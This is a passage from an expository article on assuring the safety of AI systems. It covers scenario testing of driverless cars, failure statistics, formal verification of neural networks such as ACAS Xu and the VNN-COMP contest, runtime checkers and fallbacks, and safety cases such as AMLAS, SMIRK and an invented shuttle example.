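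Finally, somebody has to notice each failure. Fatal crashes are easy to notice, but an agency that never finds out about its wrongful fraud accusations could collect 30,000 apparently clean cases from a system that makes such errors every day.

### Choosing the difficult cases

Most driving is uneventful, so developers learn little from most test miles. Scenario-based testing is meant to save time by focusing on difficult situations, on a test track, on public roads or, most often, in a simulator. Developers describe a type of event and give ranges for its details, such as a car cutting in from the next lane at 20 to 60 miles per hour. They then pick exact values for each test.

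*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) shows how this works for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The researchers divided driving into skills and, for most of them, calculated how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate, or how quickly it would have to change lanes, to stay safe in each possible case. They discarded cases that were trivial or physically impossible and drew tests from the remaining low-, medium- and high-risk cases. This produced, for example, 91 tests of turning left across oncoming traffic and 33 of responding to a pedestrian or cyclist crossing away from a crosswalk.

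A targeted search finds failures quickly. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a method called Foresee predicted which moments in a simulated drive were risky and concentrated the tests there. In one comparison, it produced 73 collisions in 4.7 hours of simulation, or 15.5 an hour. An exhaustive search produced 271 in 64 hours, or 4.2 an hour. Both results help developers find faults to fix, but they don't show how often the car would crash on a real road, because the researchers chose dangerous moments to test.

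*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would connect the two. This is the probability of failure per scenario, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. To estimate it, testers multiply the failure probability in each kind of scenario by that kind's share of real driving, and add the results. The calculation for foggy and clear trips above is a small example. The method lets testers study rare situations intensively without exaggerating their importance, but they must know the operational profile, and nobody has a reliable one for all the roads a car might drive on.

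Without such a measure, developers do not know when to stop testing. They often aim for coverage, which means testing every combination of conditions on a list. But someone has to decide how finely to divide speeds, distances and weather, and even full coverage does not give the probability of a crash. Regulators most need to know this probability, called the residual risk because it is the risk that remains after testing and safeguards.

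*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a definite stopping rule. Among other things, testers must run at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent tests for each combination of conditions they track, where ε is the tolerated error in the measured success rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that error. For an error of one percentage point and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, this comes to about 18,400 tests per combination, which is feasible in a simulator. However, an error of one percentage point is far too coarse for a system that should fail less than once in 10,000 cases. Reducing the error to one in 10,000 would take about 184 million tests per combination.

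### Neither method always wins

Zhao and colleagues prove that testing a car on difficult scenarios does not always make it safer than testing it on the same number of ordinary ones. In their simplest model, the car has one fault, which the developers remove completely if a test reveals it. The better method is therefore the one more likely to reveal the fault.

Suppose the developers run 10,000 tests across 100 kinds of scenario. The fault affects one in 100 cases of a single kind, but they do not know which kind. Scenario-based testing runs 100 tests of each kind, so it has a 63 percent chance of finding the fault. Ordinary driving tests each kind only as often as it occurs on the road. If the affected kind makes up one in 10,000 real situations, ordinary driving will test it about once and have a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. If it makes up a fifth of real situations, ordinary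 driving will test it about 2,000 times and almost certainly find the fault.

The number of faults found is also a poor measure of safety. In this example, the rare fault would cause one failure in a million situations and the common one would cause one in 500, so missing the common fault is far worse. Scenario testing compares better in practice than in the model, because 10,000 simulated tests cost much less than the driving needed to meet 10,000 ordinary situations. Developers can also give more tests to common situations. It is sensible to use both methods, with scenarios to find faults and a random sample of real use to estimate how many failures remain.

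### Trusting a simulator

Simulated tests are useful only if the simulated car fails about as often as the real one. Zhao and colleagues suggest a way to check this and illustrate it with made-up figures. A real car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent. The simulated car has 45 in 2,000, or 2.25 percent. The testers want 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises the confidence to 91 percent. After the developers improve the simulator, the simulated car has 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9 percent, which is close enough to the real rate to meet the 95 percent requirement.

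The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.69 and 2.98 percent. This narrow range applies only to the simulator. The real car's measured rate of 3.4 percent lies outside it, and because that figure comes from only 500 real scenarios, the car's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent.

Rare failures make the check much weaker. If a car kills someone once in 100 million miles, a few hundred real scenarios will almost certainly include no deaths, and a simulator that never shows one will seem to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physics and how its developers built it. They add that missing a real hazard is more serious than simulating a crash that could never happen, because a missed hazard can kill someone, while an impossible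 crash wastes an engineer's time.

### Does testing need a theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem make a more basic objection in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025). They argue that regulators can rely on tests only when a causal theory links the results to later performance. Crash tests work because Newton's laws imply that a car that protects its passengers in a collision at 50 kilometres per hour should also protect them at 30, where the forces are smaller. Knowing how body weight affects a dose helps drug researchers choose trial patients whose results will carry over to others. Neural networks have no comparable theory, so success on one set of questions does not guarantee success on the next.

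The paper's example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with safe and dangerous questions, and all of the dangerous ones but none of the safe ones happen to contain the word "help". A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would score full marks. But if a child asked for bomb-making instructions without using that word, the toy would answer.

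The example is convincing about tests that an examiner makes up, but Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no benchmark, however large, can indicate future behaviour. The zero-failure formula does not depend on how the system works. If the regulator drew 30,000 requests at random from those that children really make, and the toy handled all of them safely, then fewer than one in 10,000 similar requests would probably go wrong. Drug regulators rely on the same logic when they approve a medicine whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

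Stanovsky and colleagues answer that developers revise a model until it passes, so it ends up fitted to the quirks of the test, even when the questions are secret. A regulator could avoid this problem by drawing a new random sample for every version, but would have to collect and check 30,000 new cases each time. Random sampling also supports claims only about the kind of use sampled. To predict what will happen in another country, or when someone tries to trick the toy, the regulator does need some understanding of why it behaves as it does.

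The researchers propose that regulators require human oversight for every high-risk use of such systems, however well the systems score, and put warning labels on the rest. This would rule out driverless taxis as companies now run them. Regulators would also have to test the oversight itself, since, as the researchers warn, people who supervise a machine may end up approving whatever it recommends.

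## Can mathematical proof or a simpler safeguard do what testing cannot?

Testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. A correct mathematical proof can establish that a neural network's output has a stated property for every input in a defined region, including inputs nobody thought of, even if the region contains infinitely many. Nobody has to understand what the network has learned, because its weights are ordinary numbers in a known formula that a computer can analyze.

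### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network warns drivers who drift out of their lane. Its only input, x, is the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane, positive to the right and negative to the left. It has two units of a common kind called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network adds their outputs to get a warning level, y:

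h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

A buzzer sounds when y reaches 1.5. The maker wants to prove that it stays silent whenever the car is within a metre of the centre, which means showing that y is below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

A thousand tests would leave gaps between the tested positions. Instead, the maker can put the whole range through the network at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound guarantees that no position in the range gives a y above 2, but it is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. The calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require the car to be on both sides of the lane at once.

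Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. On the right, h₂ is always 0, and on the left, h₁ is always 0, so in both cases y lies between 0 and 1. Since y never exceeds 1, the buzzer stays silent. If the buzzer sounded at 0.8 instead, the property would be false, and x = 0.9 would be a counterexample.

Once the sign of a ReLU's input is known, the unit is a linear function and easy to analyse. However, n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. For 300 ReLUs, that is a 91-digit number, so a useful verifier has to avoid checking most combinations.

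### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and gives five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

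Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all had been representative and none had gone wrong, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than one encounter in 500,000 goes wrong. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to rule out some errors completely.

Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets the input and output of a ReLU be inconsistent, then repairs them. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, the program splits the problem into two cases, as in the lane example. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property. After splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the program could often settle the rest without further splits.

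Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
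| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Of the 36 networks that gave a result, 35 broke this property, but the researchers reported that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The verifier had correctly found the conflict, but people had to decide whether the networks or the requirement was wrong.

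### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 programs performed on a main set of 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Three programs answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit for each, and many answers took less than five seconds. The contest also grew to 24 main groups of queries, from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

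The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with better bounds that use straight lines instead of fixed intervals. In the lane example, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these limits, x cancels out and y is at most 1, so it proves the property without splitting.

The winner answered 94 percent of the main queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A counterexample counts as a success for the verifier, although it means the network failed. The table shows the winner's results for some of the groups.

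| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

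The overall figure makes verification look easier than it is, because nearly a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers. The VGGNet-16 result shows that programs can sometimes verify properties of a large network, but its design dates from 2014 and the result rests on only 18 queries. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The two in the contest were far smaller than VGGNet-16, and the winner still left 77 of 200 queries unanswered. No program proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers.

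Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but these queries are poor at exposing false proofs because their designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten faulty answers on other queries. Even Reluplex could not fully guarantee its results, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that can be checked separately, so that an assessor could trust a result without relying on the complicated program that found it.

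### Why a robust network can still be unsafe

Many of the image queries concern local robustness. A network is locally robust around a picture if small changes to the picture, up to a stated limit, never alter the label the network assigns. In the transformer queries, each colour value could change by at most 1 on a scale of 255.

Like the robustness requirement based on human eyesight, such a proof does not establish that the label is right. The permitted changes are also tiny compared with what happens on a road. In the contest's group of queries about a moving camera, for instance, the examples are shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. A proof covering changes that small does not show that the system works in rain or darkness.

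Each proof also covers only one picture and small changes to it, while a car's cameras keep producing new pictures. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be robust. One network labels 83.5 percent of a set of small photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2 on the 255-point scale. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 labels only 57.2 percent correctly, with a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. These percentages are themselves test results, so they apply to real use only if the test pictures resemble the pictures found there.

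ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe "close and straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but cannot describe a tumour as a range of pixel values. A hospital can therefore ask for proof that slight noise in a scan will not change a network's diagnosis, but it cannot ask for proof that the network finds every tumour.

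The ACAS Xu proofs show which advice the networks give, but not that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with other work to show this. The proofs also assume that the sensor readings are correct. Even a flawless proof that MCAS responded correctly to every angle-of-attack reading would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the readings were false.

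### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

To prove that a system is safe, an engineer must connect its outputs to what happens in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
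- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, showing how well the system meets the specification in the model.

For a driverless car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would describe the car, the weather, the road layout and how other people might behave. Using this model avoids part of the problem of defining a pedestrian, because a rule against hitting things can refer to positions and speeds in the model instead of pixels. While driving, the car would check that the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, it would switch to a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions.

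Dalrymple and colleagues' medical example is much further from practice. Its world model describes the human body, and its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. The specification restates what people want from a doctor without giving a way to check whether a system does it.

#### Can anyone trust the world model?

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world and that the verification is sound. The speaker would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, adds that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and recommends extreme scepticism about strong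 guarantees in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved in it will hold in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula also shows how demanding the task is. Suppose each mile of driving is one step. To guarantee a death rate no higher than American drivers' 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε must be at most about one in 92 million. Establishing this by observation alone would take 275 million miles of driving with no error in the model, the same distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for testing the car itself. In practice the task should be somewhat easier, because most errors in the model would not kill anyone and engineers can rely on well-tested physics.

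Engineers can make the model more cautious by allowing for everything a person might do, such as stepping into the road at any moment, instead of predicting what they will do. This makes the model easier to trust, but a car that had to be safe against every such step would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But they go too far when they suggest that without an accurate enough model, there is presumably no way to ensure safety. Random sampling can still support modest claims.

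#### Three steps out of eight

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to most AI safety frameworks, which rely on weak forms of assurance. They object that it covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts of the process.

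Aviation's record supports them. Proving that a system meets a wrong requirement would only make people more confident in an unsafe system. But verification gets much harder when a system learns, so the proposal addresses a real gap, provided somebody also does the other five steps.

#### Results since 2024

Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that AI would take over much of the work of writing specifications and proofs. AI systems have since become far better at producing proofs that a computer can check. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to build a program called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 verification contest. It answered 3,108 of the 3,373 main queries and gave no faulty answers.

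The contest also included small versions of the whole proposal. In one group of queries, the verifier had to determine whether a neural network would keep a simulated drone stable, given a model of how the drone moves. Two programs answered all 80 queries, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. But the drone moves in only two dimensions, and its world model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the physics. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

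### A main channel, a checker and a fallback

Engineers can also accept that the learned system will sometimes be wrong, and add a simpler component to stop its mistakes from causing harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this arrangement for a driverless car. The main channel uses learned components to interpret the sensor data and propose a path. A checker, or runtime monitor, approves or rejects the path. If the path is rejected, the car switches to a fallback that reduces the risk as far as possible, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

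The checker can be much simpler than the main channel. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared and takes half a second to respond. It covers 7.5 metres before it starts braking and 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, while braking. A checker that brakes the car whenever a stationary object is within 27 metres needs only a few lines of code, which engineers can review and even prove correct.

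The assessor can then claim that the car is safe, however bad the main channel is, if the checker catches every dangerous proposal and the fallback works. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such designs because the assessor has to assume little or nothing about the learned components. The assessor's hard work is then on parts that people can understand, much as it was with the simple hard-wired backup at the Sizewell B power station.

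#### When the checker has the same blind spot

The checker's arithmetic is useful only if it has the objects' locations. A nuclear plant's protection system can measure pressure and temperature directly, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a car's checker may need AI to perceive other road users. If the checker uses the same camera software as the main channel, both can fail to detect the same person.

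In an invented example, the main channel proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 100,000 miles, and in its own tests the checker misses one hazard in 1,000. If the checker is just as good at catching the main channel's mistakes, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through once in 100 million miles. But if half of those mistakes involve people neither component can detect, one gets through about every 200,000 miles, so the checker has only halved the danger. Assessors therefore need to test the checker on the main channel's actual failures.

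Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this dependence by using different kinds of sensors and software, and by putting still simpler guards around a guard that uses AI. Radar might detect something solid ahead without recognising what it is. This helps with a pedestrian in an unusual costume, but it might also make the car brake for harmless debris.

#### False alarms and missed dangers

False alarms matter because a checker makes so many decisions. Salako and Muhammad give a hypothetical example of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. The checker is right 99.99 percent of the time, but if it makes ten decisions a second, it gives a false alarm about every 40 minutes. A car that braked hard that often for no reason could cause crashes behind it. Engineers can make the checker less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

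These errors are also hard to count afterwards. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Investigators have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad also show that records which count errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can make a checker seem dangerously more reliable than it is, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

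#### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

Shutting down is an option for a nuclear reactor but not for an aircraft in flight. A car can usually stop, though not always safely, and many cars stopping at once can block a city's streets, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut. A person is not always a safe fallback either, as Boeing found when it relied on pilots to correct MCAS.

In medicine and public administration, the checker is often harder to build than the fallback. The fallback can be a person, such as a doctor who reads a doubtful scan or a caseworker who reviews a disputed claim. A simple program can check that a drug dose is below a fixed maximum and block it if not, but no simple rule can determine whether a scan labelled "no tumour" shows one, or whether a claimant flagged for fraud is honest.

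## How is an argument for safety built and tested?

Test results, proofs and runtime monitors each support a limited claim about a system, but a regulator has to decide about the whole system. A safety case is a written explanation of how these pieces of evidence fit together and where they fall short.

Most safety cases have the same parts. The top claim is what the writer wants others to believe, and the context is where and when that claim applies. Sub-claims divide the top claim into statements that are easier to check. A linking rule explains why the claim above must be true if the sub-claims are. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the lowest claims. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of these parts. Engineers often call all the parts together an argument, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes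 a common notation in which "argument" means only the linking rule.

Many older safety standards list the methods engineers must use, with stricter lists for more dangerous functions. An auditor can check that the engineers followed the list, but, as Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, nobody has to explain why following it makes the machine safe. The unstated reason may depend on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that safety functions are simple. A written argument makes such assumptions explicit. For example, if a machine uses an infrared camera to detect workers, its safety case has to state that their clothing must let enough heat through.

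### A shuttle at a crossing

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles through a town centre, on a fixed route with six pedestrian crossings. The shuttles travel at up to 8 metres per second (18 miles per hour) and brake gently, because passengers may be standing. A neural network looks for pedestrians in the camera images. A laser scanner serves as the runtime monitor and brakes the shuttle if it detects something solid on the crossing. The figures in this example are invented.

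The top claim is that when somebody is on or beside a crossing, the shuttle fails to stop for them on fewer than one approach in 100,000. The regulator has accepted one in 50,000 as the level of a careful bus driver. The context limits the claim to this route, in daylight without snow or fog, and to people who are already at the crossing when the shuttle is 30 metres away. The company must argue separately for emergency braking, which the shuttle needs if somebody runs out later.

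| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detecting people at 30 metres leaves enough room to stop | Braking calculation; track tests with a full shuttle on a wet road |
| Training data | The training images cover the people and conditions the shuttle will meet | Comparison with a month of footage from the route |
| Measured performance | The network misses somebody on fewer than one approach in 10,000 | No misses on 30,000 approaches with somebody at the crossing and a safety driver aboard |
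| Monitor | When the network misses somebody, the scanner stops the shuttle nine times in ten | The scanner stopped the shuttle on 180 of 200 simulated approaches that the network had failed |
| Use after release | The company will notice worsening performance and withdraw the shuttles in time | Automatic reports whenever the scanner and network disagree; a rehearsed withdrawal |

The braking calculation allows 8 metres for a one-second reaction time and 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop at a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. This leaves a margin of 6 metres.

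The linking rule is mostly multiplication. If the network misses somebody on fewer than one approach in 10,000, and the scanner catches nine in ten of those misses, both fail on fewer than one approach in 100,000. The requirements claim establishes that a detection comes early enough to be useful. The training-data claim gives a reason to expect the network to perform as well next month as it did in the trial, and the last claim covers the possibility that it does not. The multiplication assumes that the 200 simulated failures resemble the network's real ones. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, this assumption would be a side claim that needs its own support.

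Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through the early stages of a similar argument for a car in Britain. The car had to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and miss each one in no more than one video frame in five. They chose 50 metres because they thought a car losing 20 kilometres per hour each second would need about that distance to stop from 60. It would need only about 25 metres. The mistake is on the safe side because it leaves an extra 1.5 seconds to react, and readers can find it only because the researchers wrote down their reasoning. They also wrote down their assumption that people cross only at the crossing, which is harder to accept.

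### Three reasons to doubt the shuttle

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. A video of the shuttle driving past a pedestrian would rebut the company's claim by giving a reason to think it false. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. The three defeaters below are all undercutting.

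*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the strict way to handle a defeater, which is to treat the claim it affects, and every claim above it, as unsupported until the team resolves the doubt. The team can refute the defeater with new evidence, or accept it and change the system or the argument.

**The people who checked the trial may have missed pedestrians too.** They watched the recordings and noted who was at each crossing. If they and the network both overlooked a woman in a dark coat, the trial would not count the miss. The company therefore compares every recording with footage from fixed cameras at the crossings. It finds 11 people the checkers overlooked, but the network had detected all of them, so the company has refuted the defeater. A sample of 3,000 recordings would have been too small, because even a perfect result would have ruled out only errors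 more common than about one in 1,000, and the claim is about one in 10,000.

**The trial ran from April to August.** The network has never operated in low winter sun or around a crowd under umbrellas, and more summer driving would not provide that evidence. The company cannot show whether the shuttles are safe in those conditions, so it accepts the defeater and narrows the context. From September to March, the shuttles will carry a safety driver until there are winter results. The number in the top claim stays the same, but the claim now covers only five months of the year.

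**The scanner has changed since its test.** It kept stopping the shuttle for drifting plastic bags, so engineers added a filter that ignores shapes unlike the people in its training data. When they repeat the 200 simulated approaches with the filter on, the scanner stops the shuttle on only 140. It now misses three in ten of the network's failures instead of one in ten, so the company can claim only that the network and scanner both fail on fewer than three approaches in 100,000, or about one in 33,000. That limit is worse than the careful bus driver's failure rate, so the shuttles need a safety driver all year until the engineers improve the filter.

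Gauerhof and colleagues found gaps like the second one in JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It had no British pelican crossings, fog, running pedestrians or people with umbrellas, and most of the people were much closer than 50 metres. By a standard measure, the network they trained on it missed 29 percent of pedestrians overall and 47 percent of those who appeared smallest. They concluded that JAAD was not good enough for their purpose.

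### A real case, and the construction worker

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, explains how engineers can build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces its own argument and evidence. The data used for verification must not be used in development.

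AMLAS is most detailed about data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. These words need to be turned into requirements that somebody can check. One published model for predicting kidney failure was trained on records that were 93.6 percent male, which a requirement for balance should have prevented. The labels must be accurate too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which a model made 30 percent fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

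*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, written using AMLAS, for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that works only in a simulator. The case covers a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for these easy conditions, AMLAS required 34 separate items, including requirements, data sets, test results and arguments.

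SMIRK has a monitor that rejects images unlike its training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. Without the monitor, the network made false detections in 0.21 percent of the test images within 80 metres, more than the 0.1 percent allowed. The monitor reduced this to 0.015 percent. However, it also rejected real pedestrians, so the number of images within 50 metres in which SMIRK missed somebody rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18 to 3.2 percent.

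The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying than the total. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because he was dressed differently. Under SMIRK's rules, once the monitor rejects something, it keeps rejecting it.

Engineers independent of those who had trained the network tested it and correctly concluded that it met every requirement. One requirement allowed SMIRK to miss people in up to 7 percent of images where they were within 50 metres. In later simulated drives, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. But the monitor had shifted most of the added risk onto road workers, which the list of passes did not show.

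AMLAS cannot be used to decide whether 7 percent is acceptable. It takes the whole system's safety requirements as given and records this as an assumption that a wider safety case must justify. Since Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft systems to wrong requirements, this assumption deserves at least as much scrutiny as the 34 items. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that when there is a wide gap between what was intended and what was specified, a safety case may not reflect how safe the system is.

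### Looking for what is wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, is partly an answer to this problem. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that users of the method actively search for defeaters, and may build a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the claim. For the shuttle, someone building a counter-case would have to argue as convincingly as possible that it will hit a pedestrian, and so would have good reason to ask when the engineers last tested the scanner.

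The method is also stricter about the links between claims. Wherever possible, the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them, not just make it more plausible. The shuttle's multiplication doesn't do this without the side claim about simulated failures. Evidence should count only as far as it helps distinguish a true claim from a false one. A clean run of 100 approaches gives almost no support to the shuttle's case, because a network that missed one person in 1,000 would have a 90 percent chance of the same result. That network would have practically no chance of a clean run of 30,000 approaches.

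Some doubts will remain, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the team must accept them before it can complete the case. Some parts of a case are also deliberately untrue. The shuttle's braking calculation, for example, treats the braking force as constant. *Understanding* (2026) suggests that Assurance 2.0 should mark such useful simplifications more clearly.

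This reply to Leveson is good but incomplete. A team that wants its product approved can fill a safety case with weak defeaters and refute them all. The search for defeaters is likely to work better if some of the people searching gain nothing from a favourable result.

### Keeping the argument true after release

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the subjects it must cover, but does not set a pass mark for performance. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain how the standard connects the safety case to what happens on the road. The company attaches a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, whether or not anyone has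 been hurt.

Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while others give earlier warning. For example, the shuttle company could count how often the scanner detects a person whom the network has missed. If this happened on more than one in 10,000 approaches when somebody was at the crossing, the performance claim would fail, even if the scanner had stopped the shuttle every time.

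ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the international guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, testing, monitoring in use, and the safety argument that connects them. It supplements two older car standards, one about malfunctions and one about systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. A shuttle company could use AMLAS for the network, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in the vehicle and UL 4600 for the whole service, but it would still have to agree with the regulator on how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

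All this is easier when a company controls its own system. Lee and colleagues consider AI applications built on a language model from an outside supplier, who may change the model without notice. A safety case for the old version may then no longer apply, and the application's owner may not know. In a proposal published in January 2026, they offer reusable arguments for this situation and three others: when testers discover what a system can do only after training, when nobody can say what the right answer is, and when a decision depends on whether a risk crosses a threshold.

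Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that uses AI to evaluate bids for public contracts. There is no list of correct winners to check the system against, so an agency might argue that it does no worse than the agency's officials. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines have never had formal certification. If the officials had always favoured large firms, an AI system that did the same would pass the comparison.

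The proposal also sorts claims, arguments and evidence into standard types to make cases from different organisations easier to compare, which would help a regulator who has to read many of them. But writers may choose a template because it is available rather than because it fits.

### Can confidence be a number?

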